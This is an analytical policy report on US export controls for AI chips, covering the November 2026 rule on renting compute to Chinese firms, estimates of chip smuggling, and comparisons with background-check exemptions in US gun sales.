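Some of this renting was activity that the rule pushed into the unlicensed part of the market. The rest would have happened anyway, since companies everywhere rent computing power.

The timing suggests that US chip controls pushed a good deal of training abroad. According to the Financial Times's sources, training moved steadily abroad after April 2025, when Washington restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. People in the industry told the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Mint, that companies were taking their data abroad because smuggling chips had become harder. According to the National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand also rose suddenly into the top ten importers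 of AI chips as US controls on China tightened, although some of those chips were probably meant to be smuggled onward.

DeepSeek had accumulated a large stock of Nvidia chips before the latest bans, and Jacobs reports that it kept training inside China while its competitors went abroad. One company is a small sample, but this is what one would expect if the others were renting because they couldn't buy.

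Export licence applications are stronger evidence. Between December 2025 and May 2026, after Washington had decided to allow some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, Nvidia and its competitor AMD applied to sell 3.4 million chips there. BIS approved about 879,000, according to Goel's *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*. Alibaba got 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it requested, Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports. ByteDance and Alibaba also applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and ChinaTalk reports that BIS returned all of those applications without acting on them. Those chips would have provided about as much compute as Chinese companies were renting in total. Applicants may ask for more than they need when they expect a refusal, but these companies evidently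 wanted to own far more chips than BIS would allow.

However, the American ban didn't cause all of the renting. Beijing has at times blocked imports of the H200 to protect Chinese chipmakers, which led some companies to rent abroad. ByteDance also serves hundreds of millions of people outside China and would need data centres near them whatever the export rules were, for example to recommend videos to users in Indonesia from chips in Johor.

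The evidence doesn't show what percentage of the renting was displacement. Most of the renting for large training runs looks like displacement, because companies went to considerable trouble to do it. The engineers who carried their data in suitcases had spent more than eight weeks preparing it in Beijing, because they knew it would be hard to change much after they left. Nobody has published enough to tell how much of the renting to serve customers outside China was displacement.

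The sales ban probably still slowed Chinese developers down, but considerably less than it would have if they had been unable to rent. Renting was less secure than owning, because providers could cancel leases, as Oracle did with Tencent's. While renting still needed no licence, the Institute for Progress estimated that the US had about 16 times as much compute for training AI as China.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

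Suppose that a data centre company in Tokyo rents 400 B200s to a start-up in Shanghai and now wants to buy more chips.

The first step is to compare the rented compute with the threshold of 12 million TPP. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 400 of them come to 14.4 million and put the Tokyo company over the limit. It would have stayed under with 333. The threshold counts the compute that the data centre provides to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Once the data centre is over the threshold, anyone who knowingly supplies it with even a few more advanced chips needs a licence, and the usual exceptions for small or low-risk exports don't apply.

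The Tokyo company could try to split the work between 200 chips in Tokyo and 200 in Osaka. If the two sites share work as a single pool, BIS treats them as linked data centres and still counts 400 chips, even if the connection is purely digital. Morrison Foerster advise companies with several sites to consider whether BIS might count their chips together, and whether to keep the compute for Chinese customers separate.

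The seller must then find out who is using the chips. It needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" that the customer is Chinese, but in export law this includes being aware of a high probability that it is. To show that it had no such knowledge, the seller must obtain the results of the data centre's own checks on its customers, including whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls them. The Malaysian company that the engineers' employer registered in Kuala Lumpur would not pass an honest check. According to Holland & Knight, the seller also needs a licence if it has reason to know that a Singaporean customer is using the chips to train models for a Chinese company.

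If the data centre refuses to answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use, unless the seller can resolve the doubt before shipping. This is probably the most important provision in the rule. Without it, sellers would be safest if they never asked, and a data centre could protect its Chinese customers by keeping quiet.

The rule also covers chips that are already installed. If the Tokyo company had no Chinese customers when it bought its B200s and signed one later, BIS would treat the change of use as a "transfer" that needs authorisation, and the company itself would have to apply. Existing providers that miss the February 2027 deadline for a licence will "face future export restrictions". Ninety days is short for an industry in which, according to Tan, Chinese customers often reserve capacity for five to seven years.

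The threshold is low enough to cover all the large deals reported in the press. INF Tech's 2,300 chips are about seven times the threshold, and Tencent's 15,000 in Japan are about 45 times. Such deals may still continue, because BIS will decide each application case by case. ChinaTalk notes that BIS has not stated which factors it will consider. BIS expects only about a hundred additional applications a year.

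### What the rule leaves out

**Recommender systems.** A data centre needs no licence if it provides compute only for commercial recommender systems and the seller reports the arrangement to BIS. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest things, which excludes chatbots and anything else that generates new content. This wording is quite narrow, but a company like ByteDance needs a great deal of compute to recommend videos. ChinaTalk writes that interpreting and checking the exemption is entirely up to BIS, and cites the analyst Chris McGuire's warning that a broad reading would leave a very large loophole.

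How much this matters depends on what share of the rented chips ByteDance and others really use for recommendations, and no published estimate gives that share. Nearly all of the overseas compute that researchers have linked to Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, two of which depend heavily on one customer, which ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance. A lenient decision about one company could therefore exempt a large part of that compute.

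**Data centres inside the United States.** The rule covers only exports and transfers in foreign countries, so a Chinese company can rent any number of restricted chips in the United States without a licence. Tan thinks that some already do, although information is scarce, and that most have preferred other countries because the US government can more easily collect intelligence at home. He warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to turn to American ones.

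US data centres have plenty of room for Chinese companies. Before the rule, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, predicted that large Chinese cloud companies would lease almost 4 gigawatts of capacity overseas by 2029. ChinaTalk compares this with the 56 gigawatts of data centres expected in the US by the end of 2026, of which it would take up 7 percent. Existing customers already use most American capacity, and Chinese companies would have to outbid them. But the exemption doesn't limit how much they can rent, so everything that the rule pushes out of Malaysia could in principle move to the US. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify the point. BIS may not be able to do much about it, since Tan notes that sales to companies operating in the US aren't exports. The Remote Access Security Act was meant to give BIS the authority it lacks.

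American buyers are exempt from the separate licence requirement for Malaysia and the four other countries where BIS fears diversion, as long as the supplier reports to BIS every month. The exemption applies only to this requirement, which is based on place. WilmerHale point out that the remote-access requirement has no exception for data centres that American companies run, so it still covers companies such as Oracle that have leased compute to Chinese customers in the region. Oracle could bring chips to its site on the Indonesian island of Batam without a licence, but once it rented more than 12 million TPP there to ByteDance, both it and its suppliers would need one. The exemption depends on American companies not passing the chips themselves on to China.

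The exemption for data centres inside the United States is the most serious of the three if the aim is to stop Chinese developers from carrying out very large training runs.

### The case for leaving the gap open

Several administrations knew about the gap, and there were respectable reasons not to close it. Tan gives three: renting lets the US government see what Chinese companies are doing, preserves American companies' market share, and leaves the government with a threat it can use later.

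The argument that rentals help the US government gather intelligence is sound for data centres in the United States. Cloud providers can monitor what their customers run, although they generally say they don't, and American law lets the government collect information from them about foreigners abroad. The argument is much weaker for data centres in Malaysia. If Chinese companies prefer third countries because the US government can see less there, as Tan suspects, the loophole gave them compute while providing the United States with little information. By this reasoning, the November rule would be a good compromise, because it restricts renting chips abroad but not in the United States.

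The effect on market share is harder to judge. Nvidia contends that developers who use American chips come to depend on American technology, and would otherwise help Chinese chipmakers improve. Data centre owners in Southeast Asia might also switch to Chinese chips to avoid American paperwork. Tan notes that Chinese suppliers currently have few chips to export, so this is a worry for later years. Supporters of restrictions reply that cheap access to American compute helps Chinese developers compete with American ones, who have invested billions in their models. Both effects are probably real, but nobody has compared their size.

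The third argument is that Washington can carry out this threat only once. While renting was unrestricted, Washington could offer to leave it that way in exchange for something else. China had already shown that it could retaliate in 2025, when it restricted rare earth exports after the US extended its controls to subsidiaries of Chinese companies. But a threat loses value if it is never carried out, and every year of waiting gave Chinese developers more compute. Washington has now carried it out, and China's Foreign Ministry replied that the rule violated understandings between the two countries and promised "necessary measures".

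Opponents of restrictions also used to say that individual renters were too small to matter, which was fair for INF Tech but not for a renter leasing 100,000 chips. INF Tech's 2,300 chips are enough to adapt an advanced model but far too few to train a new one.

### Does BIS have the power to do this?

For 17 years BIS had told companies that providing computing power was a service outside its rules. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently assuming it needed a new law to regulate it. WilmerHale therefore finds it notable that BIS has gone ahead with the rule without a new law, and doubts whether BIS has the authority for every part of it.

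The requirement on sellers has a firmer legal basis than some other parts, because it applies to the export of physical chips, which BIS clearly regulates. It also depends on how the buyer will use the chips, and BIS has long set conditions of this sort. Its January 2026 rule on chip sales to China required Chinese buyers to screen their own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. Tan, writing six months before the November rule, thought BIS could restrict renting abroad by attaching such conditions to export licences.

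BIS's power to require a licence is less clear when a foreign data centre bought its chips lawfully, without conditions, and has only signed a new customer. BIS calls this a transfer within the country because the use has changed, even though the chips haven't moved and their owner and operator are the same. WilmerHale add that BIS hasn't identified which prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

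BIS now claims that the phrase "for an entity" in the 2023 rule always covered a Chinese company that remotely used more than half of a data centre's compute. On this reading, anyone who has knowingly supplied chips since 2023 to a site built for one large Chinese tenant has broken the law, and BIS invites those companies to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call BIS's statements about past deployments "contestable", and National Law Review mocks them. It is hard to see how companies could have known, because members of Congress, journalists and law firms all described renting as a gap in the law and BIS didn't correct them.

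Nvidia had reportedly told its data centre customers to keep Chinese companies below 49 percent of their capacity, which would satisfy BIS's reading of the old rule. But a data centre with more than about 1,550 H100s would exceed the new threshold of 12 million TPP if it rented 49 percent of them to Chinese companies.

A court might eventually reject some of this, but foreign data centres still have a reason to comply because they need Nvidia's next generation of chips, and BIS undoubtedly controls exports of those. Legal 500 reports that BIS is also considering import restrictions and blacklisting for companies, and even countries, that evade the rule.

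### What nobody can know yet

As of early December 2026, the rule has been in force for less than a month, so there are no results to assess. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January and may change the text. The deadline for existing providers is a month after comments close.

ChinaTalk has tried to estimate how much the rule would delay Chinese companies in reaching a given amount of compute in large clusters. For every ten percentage points of rented compute that the rule actually stops, the delay by the end of 2028 grows by slightly more than a month, so the six months in the article's title would require stopping somewhat more than half. The result depends mostly on how many licences BIS grants and how much compute Chinese companies still get through intermediaries. ChinaTalk also stresses that the delay in what Chinese models can do would probably be shorter than the delay in compute,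 because developers can learn from the outputs of American models.

There are good reasons to doubt that enforcement will be strict. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, but the Commerce Department has to apply it. The two sides have disagreed publicly about Megaspeed, a Singaporean company under investigation over possible chip smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that his department and others had wanted to blacklist the company for months, but that the decision was Commerce's. On 2 December Nvidia's top lawyer told members of Congress that Alibaba and ByteDance had contributed to feedback on the conditions for H200 sales, according to a committee summary described in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. It isn't clear whether Commerce adopted any of their suggestions.

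Figures for compute in Johor, once available, won't be enough to show whether the rule has worked. If compute there falls while Chinese companies rent more in Virginia, the rule will have moved unlicensed renting to a place where the US government can see more of it but still can't require a licence. No public register would show this, because American cloud providers don't disclose how much of their compute goes to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk asked the four largest before its April estimate, and none would say.

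## How much compute has escaped licensing through smuggling?

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent a restricted chip in Malaysia, but sending that chip to China required a licence. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks how much compute exists and who owns it, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers had sent 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. That was about a third of the compute in China and 3 percent of the world's. Epoch AI is 90 percent confident that the true total lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

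The estimate leaves out the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, which is probably about a million H100-equivalents, more than the median estimate for smuggled chips. At the upper end of the range, smuggled chips would have supplied most of the compute in China. At the lower end, journalists and prosecutors would already know about most of the smuggling.

### Two ways to count the same chips

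Epoch AI counts smuggled chips at two points, when they leave a lawful channel and when someone in China buys them. Every successfully smuggled chip passes through both, so the two totals should roughly agree.

The first method starts from twelve cases, found in indictments and newspaper investigations, in which someone allegedly diverted chips from lawful channels in 2024 and 2025. The smallest case involves six chips and the largest about 80,000. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90 percent of that.

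Not every allegation is true, and not every diverted chip reaches China. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the servers in the Supermicro case reached China, as did between none and all of the chips that appear to be missing from Megaspeed's data centres. Taking the midpoint of both ranges leaves about 190,000 H100-equivalents. If the reports are only about 80 percent accurate, this falls to about 150,000. Dividing by the share of smuggling that comes to light gives the total, which is about 600,000 if that share is 25 percent.

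That is a simplified version of a simulation that draws each input at random from a range, as ChinaTalk did for rented compute. The simulation's median is 530,000, with a 90 percent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The second method estimates how many chips pass through sellers in China, where selling them is legal and sellers can advertise. In the summer of 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to have restricted chips. Epoch AI assumes that there were between 38 and 150 sellers that year, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. At middling values of 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, they would have sold 120,000 chips. Because some buyers arrange their own supply, Epoch AI assumes that sellers handle about 82 percent of the trade, which raises the total to about 146,000. For both years together,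 the median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

To combine the methods, Epoch AI takes a weighted average of a random draw from each. The first method gets more weight because its cases come with specific quantities. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the second method's result, because both methods produce a few extremely high values. Averaging an ordinary draw with one of those raises the combined median.

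Averaging also narrows the interval, because a very low draw from one method is usually averaged with a more ordinary draw from the other. This narrowing is justified if the two methods' errors are independent, but the methods partly rely on the same evidence. Five of the twelve cases appear in both, and much of the remaining evidence comes from the same few newspapers. The real uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than the published interval.

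### What share of smuggling comes to light?

The detection rate is the biggest guess in the first method. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25 percent and a range of 10 to 80 percent, although a note to the report gives 60 percent as the upper end. Applying different rates to the 150,000 H100-equivalents from the simplified calculation shows how much depends on it:

| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled (H100-equivalents) |
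|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

The top and bottom rows almost match the interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so uncertainty about the detection rate could explain nearly all of the interval's width. Uncertainty about particular cases matters much less. At a detection rate of 25 percent, the total would be about 430,000 if Megaspeed sent nothing to China and about 780,000 if all its missing chips went there. These totals differ by less than a factor of two, compared with a factor of eight for the detection rate.

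The 25 percent figure is based on detection rates for other crimes, mainly tax evasion (about 25 percent) and corporate fraud (about 33 percent). Epoch AI argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than some other illicit trades, because identifying a repeat smuggler can expose all of their earlier shipments. The comparison with other crimes is reasonable but not very strong. Tax authorities can estimate roughly how much evasion they usually miss by auditing a random sample of taxpayers, but nobody has audited a random sample of exported chips.

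Cases also come to light slowly. The alleged Supermicro scheme began around October 2023, and prosecutors announced charges in March 2026. Some smuggling from 2025 may not become public until 2027 or 2028. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks through public records, counted only chips named in documents and trade data from a six-month window. It concluded that its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume.

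The resale method is a partial check on the first method because it doesn't need a detection rate. If its median of 700,000 H100-equivalents is right, the 150,000 in known cases are a little over 20 percent of the total, which is close to the detection rate the first method assumes. But the check is only as reliable as the guess about how many chips each seller handles, and the high end of that range is about 60 times the low end.

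### How other estimates compare

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives an earlier estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk used the 140,000 figure for 2024, counting each chip as one H100, and ran its own simulation for 2025.

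Median estimates in H100-equivalents, with 90 percent intervals:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 (adopted) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

The CNAS figure is lower than 140,000 here because Epoch AI converted the chips to H100-equivalents and some of them were older A100s. The remaining differences also come more from the type of chip than the number. Epoch's chip count for the two years is only about 25% higher than the other two estimates combined, but its total in H100-equivalents is almost 50% higher than ChinaTalk's because Epoch assumes that smugglers dealt in newer models.

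The three ranges overlap substantially, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the estimates aren't independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch borrowed much of the CNAS model for its resale method. If that model is wrong about how much a typical seller handles, all three estimates would be affected.

One new case can also change an estimate substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro indictment.

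CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable, since sellers can claim any stock they like. Still, the figure is of the same order of magnitude as the other estimates for that year.

### The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases

The two cases that dominate the evidence are at quite different stages, and no court has yet tried either.

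In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian maker of AI servers, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of American AI technology to China. One of them, a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty on 8 October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The other two are Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a former sales manager. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty, that Chang has not appeared in court, and that Sun will be sentenced in September 2027. Supermicro is not a defendant and says that its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

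Sun's plea leaves little doubt that there was a conspiracy, but it doesn't establish how many servers reached China. The indictment alleges that most of the servers ordered went there, but it explicitly places only $510 million worth in China, from April and May 2025. At the average price in the case, $510 million would buy about 29,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 141,000 for the whole $2.5 billion. Prosecutors also allege that in December 2025, when the real servers were already in China, Sun made false statements to a Commerce Department officer who inspected the supposed stock. If so, even an in-person inspection can miss smuggling on this scale.

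Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), which relays Ars Technica, reports that, in a related case, prosecutors in Taiwan have indicted nine people, reportedly including a senior Nvidia manager and two Supermicro employees.

The public evidence against Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, is weaker. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 would amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents. They may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage or at sites Nvidia hadn't counted. Megaspeed denies diverting chips, and Nvidia said in December 2025 that its own review had found no evidence of diversion, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*.

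The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025 its agents inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that the two departments announced no charges in a joint statement on 16 November 2026.

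A week later the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Megaspeed now needs permission to obtain American exports and is unlikely to get it. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* gives the official reason as a "significant risk" that the companies could divert chips, which is a much lower standard than proof that they did. In early December prosecutors were working towards possible charges against people associated with Megaspeed, according to HeadTopics' *FBI investiga a Alice Huang y Megaspeed por contrabando de chips Nvidia*, which cites CNN.

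Alibaba is Megaspeed's largest customer and may have lawfully rented many of the 86,000 catalogued chips. Only chips that physically went to China would count as smuggled.

The wider enforcement record is growing. The joint statement quoted in dpa-AFX's *US Govt. Confirms Investigating Megaspeed Over Chip Exports* counts seventeen defendants charged over alleged semiconductor smuggling, in six investigations under the Trump administration. It does not give the number of convictions.

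### The Malaysian trade records

In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the average price in the Supermicro case.

Smuggling would explain why the Chinese figure is larger. Selling the chips is legal in China, so an importer has little reason to hide them from Chinese customs, while an exporter in Malaysia has a strong reason not to declare their destination.

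The gap in the trade records could also have innocent explanations. Two countries' trade figures often disagree because customs officers classify goods differently or because one country doesn't count goods that merely pass through it. Some of the servers may have contained no restricted chips. Epoch AI claims only that the records are "consistent with" more than $3 billion of smuggling. Adding the 180,000 to the earlier totals could also double-count servers that already appear in the known cases. But the trade records show a large gap without relying on a journalist or prosecutor to find a smuggler, which makes the lowest estimates harder to believe.

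### Why smuggling grew in 2025

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved about 169,000 chips in 2024 and 280,000 in 2025. The number of chips rose by two thirds, but their total compute tripled because roughly half the chips in 2025 were Blackwells, which are more than twice as powerful as an H100.

Some of this growth was a response to tighter controls, especially the restriction of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025. The Financial Times reported that over the next three months, smugglers brought in more than $1 billion worth of AI chips, which Epoch converts to about 44,000 H100-equivalents.

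That is close to the supply the restriction had taken away. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese companies had lawfully bought about 1.5 million H20s, equivalent to 224,000 H100s, or about 45,000 a quarter over the roughly five quarters in which Nvidia could sell them. The ban still hurt Chinese companies, because some of the smuggling would have happened without it, smuggled chips are more expensive, and the H20's large memory makes it better at running models than the conversion suggests. But subtracting the lost H20s from China's supply without counting the smuggled chips would have overestimated the ban's effect.

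Epoch AI also built this response into its model. Because one seller had reportedly moved almost $400 million worth of chips during the ban, the model assumes sellers could handle up to 40,000 chips a year in those months, instead of 12,000. The growth in 2025 therefore comes partly from this assumption, although there is evidence for it.

It isn't clear whether smuggling has kept growing since. The US has approved some chip sales to China, which should reduce the incentive to smuggle, and authorities have disrupted several large operations. But new cases keep appearing. Constantin notes that in early October 2026, American prosecutors charged a Californian with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China.

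### Does smuggling show that licensing fails?

If the aim is to see who holds large amounts of compute, export licensing has clearly failed for the chips that reached China. The upper end of Epoch's interval for smuggled compute is more than five times the lower end, and ChinaTalk's range is wider still. ChinaTalk complains that working out China's compute "should not have required this much guesswork".

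Whether smuggling enables very large unapproved training runs depends on how many smuggled chips one developer can gather. One smuggler reportedly handled an order for 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, for a single Chinese customer. At 40 percent utilisation, those chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in four months and 10^26 in a little over three years. A customer who received about 14,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of the compute in the Supermicro case, could reach 10^26 in seven months.

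Nobody has shown publicly that one customer got that many. ChinaTalk also questions how much smuggled compute is usable in large clusters, because Nvidia won't service the chips, though other engineers may be able to repair them. The export rules therefore probably haven't kept unapproved developers below the EU's threshold of 10^25, and it is unclear whether they have kept smuggled chips from supporting a run above California's threshold of 10^26.

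This doesn't show that licensing can't work, because BIS has had to police a trade worth billions of dollars with very little money. CNAS put BIS's annual budget for export enforcement at about $55 million, less than half of the estimated $140 million in profits from just three reported smuggling cases. That budget had shrunk in real terms even as BIS took on new controls on AI chips and on trade with Russia. A well-funded agency might have caught much more. If so, supporters of licensing should include the cost of that agency in their proposals, and not assume that companies will comply because the rule exists.

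### Do the controls still bind?

Despite this smuggling, buyers who need no licence have obtained far more compute. The compute that smugglers sent to China in two years was comparable to what xAI, one American developer, had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Chinese chipmakers can't easily fill the gap, because Huawei, the largest of them, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

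This comparison doesn't prove that the controls caused the difference, since American companies might have bought most of the chips anyway. A better test is whether Chinese companies wanted many more chips than they could get. Nvidia's and AMD's export applications covered 3.4 million chips, twelve times as many as smugglers delivered in all of 2025. Even if the applications overstated demand threefold, demand would still be four times the smuggled supply.

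Prices mostly support the same conclusion. Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI, and nobody would pay that if the chips were easy to buy lawfully. But a September 2024 Financial Times headline, cited by CNAS, reported that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which is hard to reconcile with a severe shortage, at least at that time.

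On balance, the controls seem to have left Chinese companies with much less compute than they would buy if they could. Smuggling has weakened the controls, but it is expensive and hasn't replaced open trade. For a government that aims to stay ahead of China, this is a partial success.

Smuggled chips make up three percent of the world's compute. That small share should not reassure a government that wants to keep everyone without a licence below a fixed level, because 660,000 H100s in one cluster could perform 10^26 FLOP in less than five days. The smuggled chips aren't in one cluster, and some have surely broken down, but a hundredth of them could do the same in about 15 months.

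Export licensing is also unusually hard to enforce, because smuggled chips end up in a country that doesn't apply the rule. American inspectors can't search a data centre in Shanghai, and people who sell restricted chips there aren't breaking Chinese law. A government that licensed compute within its own borders could inspect buildings and prosecute sellers, so it would probably lose a smaller share of compute to unregistered actors. But its developers could also move their training to a country that requires no licence, which Chinese buyers of smuggled chips didn't need to do.

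## What do exemptions in older licensing regimes show?

The United States has restricted exports of AI chips only since 2022, so chip licensing has a short record, but some older regimes have had exemptions for decades. US federal law exempts private gun sales from background checks. US banks don't have to report a cash deposit of $10,000 or less. For thirty years, international inspectors had almost no rights in countries that claimed to have very little nuclear material.

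### Guns sold privately

A licensed gun dealer in the United States must run a background check on every buyer to see whether the law bars that person from owning a gun, for example because of a felony conviction. Federal law does not require this of a private seller, such as someone selling a gun to a neighbour. *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws* reports that 21 states and the District of Columbia require checks for most private handgun sales.

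Nobody records gun sales made without a background check, so estimates of their number come from surveys. *A synthetic control study of the effects of comprehensive background check policies* (Charbonneau, McCort and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 28 to 43 percent of guns come from someone other than a licensed dealer. Some private sellers arrange a check anyway. *Comprehensive background check policy and firearm background checks in three US states* (Castillo-Carniglia, Kagawa and colleagues) puts the private share at 36 to 40 percent and assumes that half of those transfers involve a check. On those figures, nearly one in five guns changes hands without a check.

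According to Castillo-Carniglia, Webster and Wintemute (2019), in *Effect on background checks of newly-enacted comprehensive background check policies*, 95 percent of prohibited people who got a gun for a crime relied on sellers who didn't have to run background checks. That figure comes from research on offenders in the states with the least strict gun laws, so it may be too high for the country as a whole. But it would have to be far too high to change the conclusion that exempt sellers supply most of the buyers the law is meant to stop.

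The same is likely to happen with compute. Developers who expect the regulator to refuse them a licence have the strongest reason to look for an exempt provider. If 95 percent of compute were licensed, most of the training runs the regulator wanted to prevent could still take place on the other 5 percent.

### What happened when states closed the exemption

Delaware and Colorado extended background checks to private sales in July 2013, and Washington State did so in December 2014. If sellers had obeyed, the number of checks should have risen by about 28 percent. Out of every 100 guns, about 38 would have changed hands privately, and in states without such a law about 57 percent of private transfers go unchecked, which leaves about 22 guns unchecked. Checking those as well would raise the number of checks from 78 to 100. Castillo-Carniglia and colleagues expected an increase of about 27 percent.

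To estimate what would have happened without the new laws, the study compared each state with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of states without such a law whose earlier numbers had followed a similar path. Background checks rose by 22 to 34 percent in Delaware, depending on the type of gun, though the increase began only about ten months after the law took effect. The study found no overall change in Colorado or Washington.

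The researchers think the most likely explanations are low compliance and weak enforcement. In Washington, gun owners held an "I will not comply" rally at the state capitol and openly exchanged guns without checks, after the police had announced that they wouldn't arrest anyone for it. Many county law enforcement officials in Colorado reportedly said they would not enforce the law. Some Colorado gun shops also refused to process checks for private sellers, so even sellers who wanted to comply might have had trouble. But nobody has measured how many sales these protests affected, and the researchers couldn't obtain information on compliance in Delaware, where the law seemed to work.

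Another possibility is that there were few private sales to check. In Colorado, private sales made up only about 5 percent of handgun checks after the law took effect, and the study couldn't have detected an overall increase smaller than that. But that share would be small if people rarely sold guns privately, and also if they often did so and skipped the check.

Castillo-Carniglia and colleagues later followed Washington for two more years and added Oregon, whose law dates from August 2015. Handgun checks rose by about 18 percent in Oregon. The estimated rise in Washington was 4 percent, which could easily have been due to chance. However, private sales grew from 1.3 percent of Washington's checks in the first year to 4.8 percent in the last, which suggests that sellers were slowly getting used to the law.

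The same survey research suggests that in states that require checks on private sales, about 26 percent of private transfers happen without one, compared with 57 percent elsewhere. If the laws caused the whole difference, they cut the share of unchecked transfers by a little more than half. Some sellers who skip the check may not know it is required. In a 2019 survey described in *Knowledge of State Gun Laws Among US Adults in Gun-Owning Households*, 11 percent of gun owners wrongly believed that their state didn't require a check for private sales.

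### Did fewer people get shot?

California has required checks on private sales since 1991, so its law has had far longer to take effect. A study led by Castillo-Carniglia found no net change in the state's firearm homicide rate over the following ten years. California had also begun to bar people convicted of violent misdemeanours from owning guns, so the study measured the combined effect of both measures. According to a description of the study posted by Fenix Ammo, an ammunition seller, the researchers again considered non-compliance a possible explanation.

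Newer studies have mostly reached similar results. *Effects of comprehensive background-check policies on firearm fatalities in 4 states* found no clear change in firearm homicides in Colorado, Oregon or Washington, and its model fitted Delaware too poorly to be useful. Charbonneau and colleagues studied gun robberies and assaults in those four states and Vermont, and their results were also "largely null".

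These results don't prove that the laws had no effect. In the study by Charbonneau and colleagues, the estimate for gun robberies ranged from a fall of 9.7 per 100,000 people to a rise of 8.4, compared with a usual rate of about 30. The laws could have cut gun robberies by almost a third without the study detecting it. Some studies that pooled many states found lower homicide rates where private sales require checks. RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) rated the evidence for a reduction in total homicides as "moderate", its second-highest grade.

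The evidence that closing the exemption saved lives is therefore mixed. The evidence that sellers didn't reliably comply is stronger, because the number of checks barely changed in two of the first three states. A law that relies on checks can't have much effect if sellers don't run them.

### Permits for buyers

Some states require a permit to buy a gun. The buyer applies to a public authority, usually the police, which runs the background check before the buyer approaches any seller.

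Siegel (2024), in *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates*, compared permit requirements with point-of-sale background checks across 48 states from 1976 to 2022. After a state began to require permits for all guns, its firearm homicide rate fell by about 18 percent relative to other states. Siegel found no reduction in states that required only a check at the point of sale. Permit laws had no clear relation to homicides committed without guns, as one would expect if the permits themselves reduced gun homicides.

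The 18 percent estimate is quite uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2 to 32 percent. Gun deaths may also have already been falling in the states that adopted permits. Studies of individual states report larger effects, such as a 28 to 40 percent drop in firearm homicides after Connecticut introduced permits, but *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* points out that this research covers only Connecticut's law and the repeal of Missouri's. RAND (2026) reported greater confidence that permit laws reduce homicides, but still said only that they "may" do so.

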